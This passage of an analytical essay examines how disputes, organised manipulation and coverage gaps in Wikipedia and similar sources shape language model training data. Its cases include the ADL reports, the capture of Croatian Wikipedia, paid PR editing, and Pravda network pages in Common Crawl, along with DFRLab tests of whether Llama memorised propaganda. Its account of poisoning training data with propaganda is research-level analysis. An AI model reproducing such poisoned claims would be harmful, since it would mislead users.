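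Its examples of changed text are stronger, because anyone can check them in the revision histories. In October 2023, an editor moved the sentence about governments that designate Hamas a terrorist group from the start of the article's second paragraph to near the end of the fourth. The next month, an editor deleted citations to peer-reviewed research on suicide attacks from "Palestinian political violence". Editors changed the opening of "Zionism" to describe Zionists as wanting a state with "as much land, as many Jews, and as few Palestinian Arabs as possible". In February 2025, a previously uninvolved administrator banned further discussion of that wording for 12 months.

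These edits all shift the emphasis in one direction. Whether they made the articles worse depends on whether the earlier versions were balanced. The ADL, which chose the examples, mostly assumes they were. Many historians would defend the sentence on Zionism as a fair account of what the movement's leaders wanted, while many of the sentence's critics would say that, true or not, it doesn't belong in an opening paragraph.

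The ADL's findings on the Arabic edition have received less attention, though they don't depend on whether editors coordinated. The ADL found a section on women in Hamas that praised, in the first person plural, mothers who raise their children to love jihad. The same section called suicide bombers "martyrs", and other sections had only one or two citations, with dead links. This violates the neutrality rule on any reading. The Arabic articles that Baker and Al Sawadi sampled had relatively little conflict, but an undisputed page may be more slanted than a constantly disputed one.

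The Wikimedia Foundation rejected the report, telling Duffy that the claims were "unsupported and problematic" and that the ADL had kept misrepresenting Wikipedia's policies since the 2024 rating. Washington Examiner's *ADL report accuses Wikipedia editors of antisemitic bias* (2025) also reports the Foundation's complaint that the data did not support the conclusions and that the ADL had not contacted it before publishing. The Foundation did not address the individual edits in these replies. The report wrongly states that Wikipedia has no procedure for marking a source as reliable on some topics but not on others, although editors had rated the ADL itself in that way.

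Nineteen months later, ADL's *Damage Done* (2026) examined what the sanctioned editors had left behind. Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), a sympathetic account, gives the main findings. Six editors had received topic bans and three site bans, but nobody had systematically reviewed their work. On six major articles, including "Hamas", "Zionism" and "Gaza war", 91% of one site-banned editor's work remained. Coordinated activity had fallen by about 95%, but the ADL identified 19 accounts that it believed were continuing the campaign more quietly. Eleven were new to its list, and together they had made the latest edit on about 60% of 229 articles.

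The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them* (2026) describes one of the surviving changes. In November 2023, an editor cut about 24,400 characters from "Gaza war", including forensic evidence of atrocities in the October 7 attacks. According to the ADL, the article now mentions these acts only briefly, as reported claims.

The 91% figure lacks a comparison. Any prolific editor's work might survive at that rate, particularly on protected pages, and text can survive because other editors think it is correct. The count of latest edits is even weaker evidence, since someone who only fixes a comma in a long article has made its latest edit. But the follow-up does illustrate how the rules work, since the committee punished people for their conduct and the articles stayed much as they were.

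The "Gaza genocide" dispute shows that editors can all follow the rules and still reach opposite results. Wales could cite the instruction not to state seriously contested claims as facts. Editors who defend the sentence can reply that the same rule requires editors to weigh reliable sources, so genocide scholars and a UN inquiry should count for more than governments with an interest in the answer. Both are reasonable readings of neutral point of view, and the rule doesn't settle which is right.

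### What a snapshot keeps

A snapshot of the articles contains the wording that prevailed but no record of the dispute. In the cleaned text, the opening of "Zionism" has the same form as the opening of "Helium", so a model trained on both has no sign that an administrator had to forbid further argument about the first. Warning banners would be a poor substitute for that record even if developers kept them. Yasseri and colleagues noticed that fiercely disputed pages such as "Gdansk" and "Euthanasia" had no controversy tag. Technology companies that followed the ADL's advice to leave out articles with a neutrality tag would therefore still include much of the content that worries the ADL.

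Some disputes leave a trace in the text. Greenstein and Zhu recount an earlier study of a dispute over gun control in which neither side persuaded the other and the two agreed on wording for each point of view. A model trained on that article would learn that people disagree and roughly what each side thinks. It would learn neither from an article in which one side won outright and stated its view as fact.

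Some successful edits also affect models less than they affect readers. According to the ADL, three days after the October 7 attacks an editor moved most of the "Hamas" article's material on antisemitism, human shields and human rights abuses into a separate article, "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting nearly a million views a day, and few of those readers would have clicked through. A snapshot includes both articles regardless of traffic, so a model would still train on the material, though apart from the main description of Hamas. A change of title may affect models more than readers, because other articles often repeat the title when they link to the page. A phrase like "Gaza genocide" can spread this way through articles on other subjects.

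Perhaps the loss of the record doesn't matter. An encyclopedia is meant to weigh sources so that its readers don't have to, and arguably a model should just learn the result, as it should on vaccines and autism. Talk pages are also full of bad arguments, and Yasseri and colleagues found that many of the less active participants were fierce and sometimes irrational. The roughly 99% of articles that develop peacefully have little record of dispute to lose.

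This is convincing if the sources largely agree and the dispute was about a fact. It is much less convincing for "Zionism" or the Nuseirat article. A settled text reflects the best sources only if editors settled it by weighing sources, but an argument can also end because editors are exhausted, outnumbered or stopped by a moratorium. The editors who fight over the articles can also help decide which sources count as the best. No source can establish that "massacre" belongs in a title, because historians who agree about every death at Nuseirat could still disagree about whether to use the word.

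A developer could teach a model both what an article says and how firmly editors agreed on it, without including the whole dispute. Suppose Wikipedia states two claims in its own voice, one that no scholar disputes and one that barely survived a request for comment. A careful reader who checks the talk pages will trust the first more, but a model trained only on the articles has little reason to treat them differently. It can learn about the disagreement over Gaza from other texts, but it probably can't do so for an obscure subject.

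## Who manipulates crowd-edited sources, and how much of it lasts?

Most of the editors who fought over Gaza and Zionism argued in public and could claim to be following Wikipedia's rules. Organised manipulation, by contrast, is coordinated or paid editing that breaks a source's rules to favour a client, a state or a cause. In the two best-documented cases, administrators took over a whole language edition, and a public relations firm was accused of hiding its work for clients. A third, less clear case is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that Wikipedia articles cite as sources. How long the changes stay up matters a great deal for language models, because a developer may copy the encyclopedia before they are removed.

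### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia. They gave its history articles a far-right slant, added falsehoods and blocked editors who objected. The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime during the Second World War. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* reports that the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" between 2017 and 2020, while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp". The Croatian article also gave deniers' much lower figures for the number of victims the same weight as historians' estimates, which made it look balanced. A model trained on the article would have no way to detect the distortion.

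To learn why this happened on Croatian Wikipedia but not on Serbian Wikipedia, the researchers interviewed 15 people, most of them editors of one of the two. The languages are very similar, and the two editions were the same age. Both were attractive targets because each reached about 4 million devices a month and had readers who cared about national history. A joint Serbo-Croatian edition reached half as many devices, and one editor called it "a place for outcasts".

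The Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia differed in who could gain power. A founder of the Serbian edition made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and let anyone who stayed for two months appoint other administrators. On the Croatian edition, for a time, practically the only active editor who could appoint administrators was one person, and newcomers rose through personal ties to that person's circle. The group came to make decisions in private chats and used fake accounts to win elections. It also gave allies access to the tool that detects fake accounts.

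The Croatian edition had no written policy on blocking editors and no procedure for removing an administrator. One editor recalled an administrator citing a rule against hate speech to block someone who had pointed out the far-right bias. The Serbian edition had written rules on both. It also had a local Wikimedia association, a registered non-profit whose existence invited outside scrutiny.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of one edition that was taken over and one that wasn't. The Serbian edition also had far more active editors (318 a month, against 181), and the interviews can't separate the effect of editor numbers from that of rules. The interviewees also already knew the outcome. Some support comes from the Azerbaijani Wikipedia, where editors complained of abusive blocks, fake accounts, decisions made in private chats and revisionist articles on the Armenian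 genocide.

Recent bans make the Serbian Wikipedia a weaker example of resistance, though they don't show that anyone had captured it. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of the edition's editors, including administrators, from all its projects. The Foundation gave no public reasons. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government slant, but an experienced editor said the six had no apparent connection to one another and included both supporters and opponents of the government.

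Capture is probably the worst case for a model, because the people who would normally undo a bad edit have lost the power to do so. A snapshot of Croatian Wikipedia taken at any time between 2017 and 2020 probably contains the false description of Jasenovac. No study seems to have tested whether models trained on such snapshots describe the camp differently.

### Editing for clients

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, accused the London firm Portland Communications of paying middlemen to edit its clients' Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia allows paid editing only if the editor discloses it. The Bureau linked the work to 26 accounts, which made edits from 2016 to 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Bureau attributed the edits up to 2021 to a separate firm, Web3 Consulting.

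The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reports that Qatar, a client of the PR firm Portland, was facing heavy criticism over the deaths of migrant workers who built stadiums for the 2022 World Cup. Six former Portland employees said that Qatar did not want readers to come across the worst material straight away. The Bureau examined the edits and found that they added caveats to critical reporting or buried it under more favourable material, which an editor can do without writing anything false. They also obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen.

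Other edits removed text altogether. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* reports that in 2020 and 2021, accounts linked to Web3 deleted an entire section from the article on AGRA, an African farming programme that the Gates Foundation helps to fund. The section summarised evaluations of the programme. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against industrial agriculture and is not a neutral observer of AGRA, but anyone can check deletions in the article's revision history.

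Portland denies the allegations. A spokesperson told The Guardian that the firm "does not have a relationship with the firm mentioned" and strictly follows the guidelines of every platform. That statement is in the present tense, so it leaves open whether the two firms worked together in the years at issue. The revision histories show what the accounts changed but not who paid for the changes, and the Bureau relies heavily on former employees, whose identities it protects, to establish who paid. Air Mail reports that Portland's founder, Tim Allan, resigned as the British prime minister's communications chief in February 2026. There is no evidence that Allan, who left Portland in 2019, was involved in the editing.

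The following month, Elon Musk endorsed a post claiming that the investigation had exposed Wikipedia as "corrupt to its core". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* called this a complete distortion and said the Bureau's reporting had shown how difficult it is to break the rules on paid editing. The case partly supports this, since the paid editing took middlemen and years of effort, and administrators still blocked the accounts in 2024. But journalists can only describe the networks that someone has found, and nobody knows how many others there are.

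### Links to propaganda sites

The Pravda network consists of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it machine-translated. The Finland-based group CheckFirst and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Wikipedia for links to these sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (March 2025) reports 1,907 links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths were in the Russian (922) or Ukrainian (580) editions, and the English edition had 133.

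DFRLab warns that such citations can launder claims from outlets under sanctions, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, and it calls some of the patterns "strategic". But it does not identify who added the links, and some of its evidence points to ordinary editors. On the Ukrainian edition, many of the articles with Pravda links documented Russian military losses and called the war an invasion, which a Kremlin operative would be unlikely to support. The site with the most links was the network's oldest, crimea-news, which a volunteer could easily mistake for a local news outlet. Many of the links may have come from people who needed a source for a date or an appointment and didn't know who ran the site.

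Even an innocent link makes the network look more respectable to readers. The link affects a model less directly, because developers usually keep only the sentence it supported, which may well be true and uncontroversial. The link matters more for a quality filter like LLaMA's, because a propaganda site could become one of the filter's examples of good pages.

### Manipulation or advocacy?

Wikipedia's rules allow editors to have a cause. For example, an animal welfare campaigner can add a well-sourced paragraph on cages to an article about eggs. However, the rules forbid canvassing. Gizmodo describes off-wiki canvassing as trying to bring outsiders into an internal discussion to influence its outcome.

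In June 2026, editors banned Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales and has long accused it of left-wing bias. Sanger had proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group to bring in more viewpoints, mostly right-leaning ones. While editors were debating whether to recognise it, he shared a link to the debate with his roughly 90,000 followers on X. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* quotes the post, in which he noted that there were "lots opposed" and "also lots in favor" but didn't tell anyone how to vote.

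*An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasons for the ban. The editor who closed the discussion found general agreement that Sanger had canvassed and was "not here to constructively build the encyclopedia". Many editors also feared that he was encouraging people to expose administrators' identities. One of them later pointed out that repressive governments have jailed editors whose names became known. Some wanted a milder penalty that would have kept Sanger out of policy debates, but it didn't win enough support.

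Sanger calls his ban mob rule, objecting that there were no formal charges and no separation between prosecutors and judges. An administrator imposed the ban before the minimum 72 hours of discussion had passed, and a second administrator had to reinstate it after a ten-hour gap. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, Sanger argues that a small clique of ideologues has captured the site and bans anyone who won't conform. One editor who defended him thought a reprimand and a short ban would have been enough, and that people had punished him for what they feared he might do.

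Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* takes the opposite view, arguing that proposing the project was not an offence and that the canvassing rule exists to protect open discussion. An administrator told 404 Media that they had warned Sanger about similar behaviour two months earlier.

The finding of canvassing seems right. Sanger's wording was even-handed, but he was addressing a sympathetic audience, and a few hundred sympathetic strangers can overwhelm a discussion among a few dozen editors. The indefinite ban is more debatable. Sanger's broader complaint also has some merit, because a rule against recruiting allies least burdens people whose allies are already there. If Wikipedia's regular editors lean one way, the rule helps to preserve that lean, even when administrators apply it fairly.

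The Sanger affair affects a model much less than the alleged work for Qatar. Sanger acted under his own name, and the post concerned a policy debate rather than the text of an article. The hidden edits changed what articles emphasised. Rule-breaking is also an imperfect test of whether a text is reliable. On the Croatian Wikipedia, the manipulators enforced the rules, and at Baidu Baike censorship is company policy.

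### How long bad edits survive

Obvious damage doesn't usually last long on a busy article. Volunteers have software that helps them find and undo suspicious edits quickly, and they can respond immediately even to an accurate addition. *Wikipedian governor-elect of Alaska* (Bri, Beta Beta Beta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the article "Tomb of the Unknown Soldier" gained a passage about a guard scolding the politician Pete Hegseth. Daily views rose from just over a thousand to more than 130,000 in two days, and editors removed the passage several times before it returned.

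Small edits are harder to catch. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that professional manipulators know incremental edits "are likely to stick for longer". In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), Fittarelli adds that such edits make a narrative credible because people hardly notice them.

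Wikipedia's procedures help them too. An editor can remove an insult without discussion, but to remove an accurate, well-sourced sentence, they have to argue that it gives the wrong emphasis. When editors can't agree, the existing wording tends to stay, so a slanted sentence that goes unchallenged for a year becomes the default. Deletions are even harder to spot. To notice the one in the AGRA article, a reader would have had to know that it once had a section on evaluations.

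The number of bad edits in a snapshot depends as much on how long they last as on how often people make them. On average,

bad edits live at any moment = bad edits made per day × average number of days each survives

A site can be very good at removing vandalism and still give developers a lot of manipulated text, because subtle changes can last much longer. To take invented numbers, suppose vandals make 1,000 edits a day and editors undo each one after ten minutes on average. A snapshot of the site would contain about seven of them. If paid editors also made just two subtle changes a day, and each lasted three years, the same snapshot would contain about 2,190 of those.

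Nobody has good figures for the subtle edits. Counts of reverts leave out edits that nobody caught, and programs that predict reverts are trained on the edits that people did catch. Reading edits by hand is slower but avoids some of this problem. Formisano and colleagues used both revert data and hand labelling to study US politicians' pages during the 2024 election, labelling more than 1,700 edits by hand.

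The known cases suggest that subtle changes can last for years. The false description of Jasenovac stood from 2017 to 2020. The accounts were blocked at least two years after the cuts to the AGRA article, although other editors may have restored some of the material sooner. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, within that period. If the section was still missing then, the text included the paid editors' preferred version.

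Banning editors who manipulate articles doesn't remove what they wrote. The ADL made this complaint about the articles on Israel and the Palestinians. According to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, the researcher Shlomit Aharoni Lir welcomed two further bans in 2026 but said that this "does not repair the content contamination they left behind". Administrators who took over Croatian Wikipedia after 2020 said that the damage was still holding it back two years later.

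Even an edit that editors soon remove can remain in a snapshot, the weakness that Carlini and colleagues exposed in 2023. Developers can now protect themselves better by using the revert estimates in Wikimedia Enterprise's 2026 dataset to leave out the riskiest pages or look for earlier versions. They could also compare snapshots from two dates to find text that editors soon rejected. It is unclear how many developers do either, and neither method would have caught the Jasenovac article, because it stayed wrong for years.

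### From an archive to a model

Web crawlers visit Pravda's sites directly, so its operators don't need Wikipedia to get their material into training data. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

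DFRLab tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had learned material of this kind. It gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab had to use older propaganda.

DFRLab tested whether Llama would reproduce an RT article from January 2023 that repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab then tried a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages over the same year, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of them.

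Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages, or Llama may have seen each of them too few times to memorise it. A third operation, run by a group of Chinese public relations firms called Glassbridge, used websites whose text appears only after the browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts, so the pages DFRLab checked in the archive were empty. Press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and Llama could recite one that promoted a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War.

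A model can pick up a claim or a tone from text that it can't recite word for word, so the Doppelgänger result doesn't rule out some influence. A model can also recite an article without adopting its views. For example, a base model that finishes an RT article in RT's words might still answer a direct question about the laboratories correctly.

DFRLab could detect no trace of nearly 10,000 archived pages, but it found a clear trace of a single article. These results give mixed support to its claim that training data has "already been compromised" and its expectation that the Pravda pages will skew future models. A text's presence in an archive doesn't prove that a model has learned it. Similarly, finding a manipulated sentence in a Wikipedia snapshot doesn't show that it changed the model.

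## What do crowd-edited sources leave out, and what do models do with the gaps?

Crowd-edited sources also affect models through what they omit. A source has a coverage gap when it systematically contains little or no material about some people, places, languages or viewpoints. Such gaps can arise without anyone breaking a rule, and editors can't fix them by reverting an edit, as they can when someone notices a manipulated sentence.

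### How large are the gaps?

Gaps are easiest to measure in biographies. In June 2026, 20.38% of the 2,135,812 biographies on English Wikipedia were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write articles about women. Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone* puts the share at 15.5% in 2015, when the group began. At that rate of increase, biographies of women would make up half the total in about 65 years.

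*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) examined Wikidata's entries on about 6.5 million people. Among those with a recorded gender, 28.71% were women. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but accounted for about 53% of citizenship statements. Only 38% of the entries had such a statement, so these regions' share of all the people covered could be different. While 88% of the entries had a description in English, 8.4% had one in Hindi and 1.8% in Swahili.

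Most of the world's more than 7,000 living languages have no Wikipedia. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, over 6,000 languages lack support on mainstream devices and software. Even a widely spoken language can have a tiny Wikipedia. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) counts about 1,600 articles in Nigerian Pidgin, which tens of millions of people speak.

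The English edition lacks some of what the smaller editions contain. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) notes that articles on the same subject in different languages contain local knowledge from separate groups of contributors and are not just translations of each other. A Bengali article about a Bengali poet may therefore include facts that appear nowhere in English.

Nobody can give a similar figure for unpublished knowledge, because there is no list of it to compare with Wikipedia. Wikipedia's verifiability rule excludes most of this knowledge.

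### Why do they exist?

People tend to write about what they know, so it matters that the great majority of Wikipedia's editors are men. A small group can also add enough entries to make a subject overrepresented. Kronk found that 7.4% of the people in Wikidata with a recorded language spoke or wrote Czech, although Czech speakers are about 0.15% of the world's population. Kronk doesn't explain this, but a few dedicated volunteers or one large import from a library catalogue could have caused it.

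*Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) summarises the clearest evidence that editors' choices affect who gets a Wikipedia biography, a study of 5,825 professors in American biology departments. Until 2018, the women were significantly less likely than the men to have a biography, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely to have one. People affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of women created since 2015. The professors' published records can't have changed nearly as much in those years, so the reversal probably came from the editors. The women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men with biographies, which suggests that editors now expect more research from a man before they write about him.

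Another cause is the notability guideline, under which a subject qualifies for an article if independent, reliable sources have covered it in depth. Notabilias' *Who gets written about?* (2026), from a commercial site, notes that the criteria don't include who the subject is. But editors have to judge what counts as enough coverage, and *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) reports findings that women and people of colour are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. Since the comparison is between similarly notable people, a lack of sources doesn't explain the whole gap. The same paper adds that existing editors may define and enforce the criteria in ways that disadvantage subjects of interest to women.

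The last cause is a lack of coverage outside Wikipedia. Black women mathematicians at NASA calculated trajectories for American space missions in the 1960s, but according to Notabilias, no national newspaper profiled any of them at the time. Even a well-meaning editor could not have written an article about them until a book and a film brought them press coverage in 2016. Women in Red can find women Wikipedia has overlooked, but only if journalists or historians have covered them. At Baidu Baike, censorship creates further gaps.

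### Rare facts

A model can't mention a fact it can't recall, so a gap in its sources affects which facts appear in its answers. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in OLMo-7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took 1,197 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer, then asked the model about it. The correlation between the logarithm of that count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight line.

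Frequency predicts the recall of individual facts less well than this suggests, because the probability is an average over many facts. When Liu and colleagues used a simple frequency cut-off to predict whether the model would recall each fact, they were right 60% to 84% of the time, depending on the language. The best cut-off for English was 108 documents, and the model correctly recalled only seven of the facts that appeared in fewer. It would probably not have recalled a fact that appeared only in one Wikipedia article and a handful of copies. The model recalled some rare facts in other languages because it had learned them in English, but this transfer was limited and mostly involved names.

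Larger models recall more. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted this curve to 16 of the models:

recall quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler linear fit, quality was about 0.08 higher for topics with ten times as many works. Within Meta's Llama family, quality was about 0.22 higher for models with ten times as many parameters. A larger model can therefore make up for a good deal of thin coverage, at least on this task.

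The number of scholarly works only approximates how much the models' training text says about a topic, and some of the topics had fewer than 50 works, which leaves a model few correct answers to give. Still, Smith and colleagues list several earlier studies that also found worse recall of rare subjects, so the general result is well established. Neither study measured Wikipedia's own contribution; Liu and colleagues counted documents of every kind.

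### From gaps to defaults

A model also can't weigh a viewpoint that is missing from its training text. In the earlier dam example, suppose the engineers published reports and the displaced villagers published nothing. Editors who followed every rule would write the article from the engineers' reports, because neutral point of view covers only views published in reliable sources. A model might still mention displacement, because it has learned about other dams, but it would have no basis for weighing what these villagers lost against the electricity.

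Gaps can also establish what counts as normal. Only 0.234% of the people in Kronk's data had a recorded sexual orientation, and 75.5% of those were not heterosexual. Volunteers presumably see no need to record that someone is heterosexual. A program that took the statements literally would infer that most people are not heterosexual, while a reader who assumed that everyone without a recorded orientation is heterosexual would conclude that nearly everyone in Wikidata is. Similarly, writers are more likely to specify that a physicist is a woman than that one is a man.

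The most thorough study of a default concerns American English. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word, and looked for them at each stage of model development. American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 sets of post-training data. They then gave ten models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. Even when both sentences had the same number of tokens, the British one was harder for every model to predict on average. In each of the five model families, the difference was larger in the post-trained version.

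The outputs followed the same pattern. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models (not all the same ones as before) to answer questions in English, between 66% and 79% of the answers read as American. The measure they used identified the right variety about 93% of the time in a test on news articles. When they asked for British English, the American share fell to between 30% and 70%. StableLM, from a British company, was among the hardest to shift. Its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, split all the test words exactly as GPT-4's did.

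This is good evidence that an imbalance can be present at every stage from data to output. It doesn't prove that the imbalance in the data caused the one in the output, because Nayeem and Rafiei didn't train models on different data mixtures. Spelling is also very different from a moral or political outlook, so a model that writes "color" may have no tendency to favour American foreign policy.

### Comparing Wikipedia with what models write

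A direct test would compare what Wikipedia covers with what a model writes about the same subject. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, came close. They asked 27 models to write about historical events and public figures from 12 countries, broke the responses into individual claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. For eight of the countries, they matched the claims to the English article and to the article in the local language. They then calculated the effective number of different claims that matched each edition:

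D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the claims that belong to group i. A model that spread its claims evenly over 100 groups would score 100, and one that kept repeating a few of them would score much lower.

The models' claims reflected the English edition significantly more than the local one for five of the eight countries, and the local edition significantly more for none. This suggests that models tend to describe a country's history the way English-language writers do. But the prompts were in English, and Wright and colleagues chose only topics with a reasonably good English article, both of which could favour the English edition. A match also doesn't show where the model learned a claim, since English-language newspapers and textbooks contain many of the same facts.

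Models' answers also depend on the language of the question. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. The models named Alexander Popov as a possible inventor of radio in 85% of their answers in Russian, but only about half of their answers in other languages. They named his Italian rival, Guglielmo Marconi, almost every time in every language. Overall, asking in the language of a claimant's country raised the odds that a model would name that claimant by about 80%.

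The most likely explanation is that Russian text mentions Popov more often, and Guey and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for the whole effect. Wikipedia doesn't seem to be the main cause. The effect was stronger for people whose countries commemorate them, for example with stamps and public holidays, while a supplementary check found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with the size of Wikipedia articles. The models' answers were also fairer overall than a reader might infer from the Popov figures, since only 4.6% of all answers presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor and left out the rivals.

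Afolabi and colleagues separated models' factual gaps about a country from their difficulties with a language. They asked eight models 100 questions about national population and health statistics, repeating each question in five languages and for three countries. In English, the models answered 49% to 50% of the questions correctly for the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 20% for Nigeria. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the score for Nigeria by another nine points. Letting the models reply in English to questions in Nigerian languages barely improved their scores, so most of the missing answers were facts the models lacked in every language.

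Accuracy generally rose with the number of Wikipedia articles in the language of the question, which Afolabi and colleagues used as a rough measure of how much web text exists. This correlation doesn't show that Wikipedia caused the difference. Nigerian Pidgin is an exception to the pattern. It has the fewest articles of the five languages, but the models lost less than three points on it, probably because so much of it resembles English. Accuracy by country doesn't simply follow the amount of text either, since the models did equally well on the United States and the United Kingdom although far more online text is about the United States.

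On questions about all 54 African countries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues think the statistics score is low because the figures are in tables inside PDF reports, while models train mostly on prose. American statistics are often in such tables too, so part of the reason may be that journalists and encyclopedia editors repeat African figures in prose less often than American ones.

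For gender, even this kind of comparison seems to be missing. Kronk writes that biases in databases such as Wikidata carry over directly into the AI systems that use them, but the study measured only the database, not any models. Models probably contain less information about women whom Wikipedia omits, but it is unknown how much less, or whether the omissions affect how models write about women in general.

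### Small languages

Wikipedia probably has its greatest direct influence on models in languages with little other text online, and its text is often worst in those languages. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports estimates that 40% to 60% of articles in four African-language editions were uncorrected machine translations, but the estimates come from a few volunteers who work on those editions, not from an audit.

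Models trained on machine-translated articles learn their mistakes in grammar and vocabulary, and volunteers may then use similar models to translate more articles. The translations also carry the original editors' choices into another language. If someone machine-translates the English article on a Nigerian election into Yorùbá, a developer who counts articles would see the gap in coverage shrink, even though the new article adds nothing that Yorùbá speakers know or think about the election.

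*M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in many languages, found that translation quality depended heavily on how well the pretraining data represented a language. But it singles out Maltese, an official EU language, as a case where carefully prepared translations and steady public investment can make quality higher than the amount of web text would suggest.

Where volunteers write little, governments may supply a large part of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state media in two large collections of web pages that developers use for pretraining. State media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages at any time, but 7.8% of the pages in Belarusian, 8.3% in Turkmen, and 17.8% in Uyghur, the language of a persecuted minority in western China.

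The Uyghur figure for state media includes public broadcasters whose governments don't control what they publish. Controlled outlets supplied 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about 10% of all the Uyghur pages. Even that 10% may not all be Chinese propaganda, because Li and colleagues also class the American government's Radio Free Asia as controlled. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, state media supplied more than 6% of the pages, all from independent broadcasters, which suggests that public broadcasters may be especially valuable sources of training data for small languages.

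These percentages describe web pages, so adding a Wikipedia snapshot to the training data would dilute them. How much this helps depends on the edition. A small edition may contain many bad translations, and it has fewer editors to resist a takeover like the one on the Croatian Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues tested how state media affects models' answers when the models consult it, rather than when they train on it. They gave four models articles to consult and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. Wikipedia articles made the English answers more accurate in seven of eight settings, while state media made them less accurate in eight of 16 and more accurate in two. The comparison favours Wikipedia, however, because the answers counted as correct came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues also cite a training experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026), in which further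 pretraining on Chinese state media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

### Does Wikipedia widen the gaps or narrow them?

Wikipedia's editors depend on newspapers, books and websites for sources, and these also neglect women, poor countries and small languages. So Wikipedia could have large gaps and still make a model's training text more balanced.

This is true in at least one case. Wikipedia was the least American of the six corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. About 73% of its regional spellings were American, compared with 75% and 77% in the two collections of web pages and 87% in a collection of books. Adding Wikipedia to web text therefore makes the mixture slightly less American. The case of the biology professors is also encouraging, because volunteers more than corrected the imbalance. And in a language like Uyghur, leaving Wikipedia out of the training data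 would increase the share of state media.

The objection is weaker for biographies in general. The finding that women are less likely to have articles than similarly notable men means that editors add to the imbalance in their sources. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata, cites a study that found Wikidata reflected real-world gender diversity while Wikipedia exaggerated the bias. Most of that evidence may predate the recent improvements. The comparison that matters for a model is with the rest of the web, but nobody seems to have measured what share of the people described there are women.

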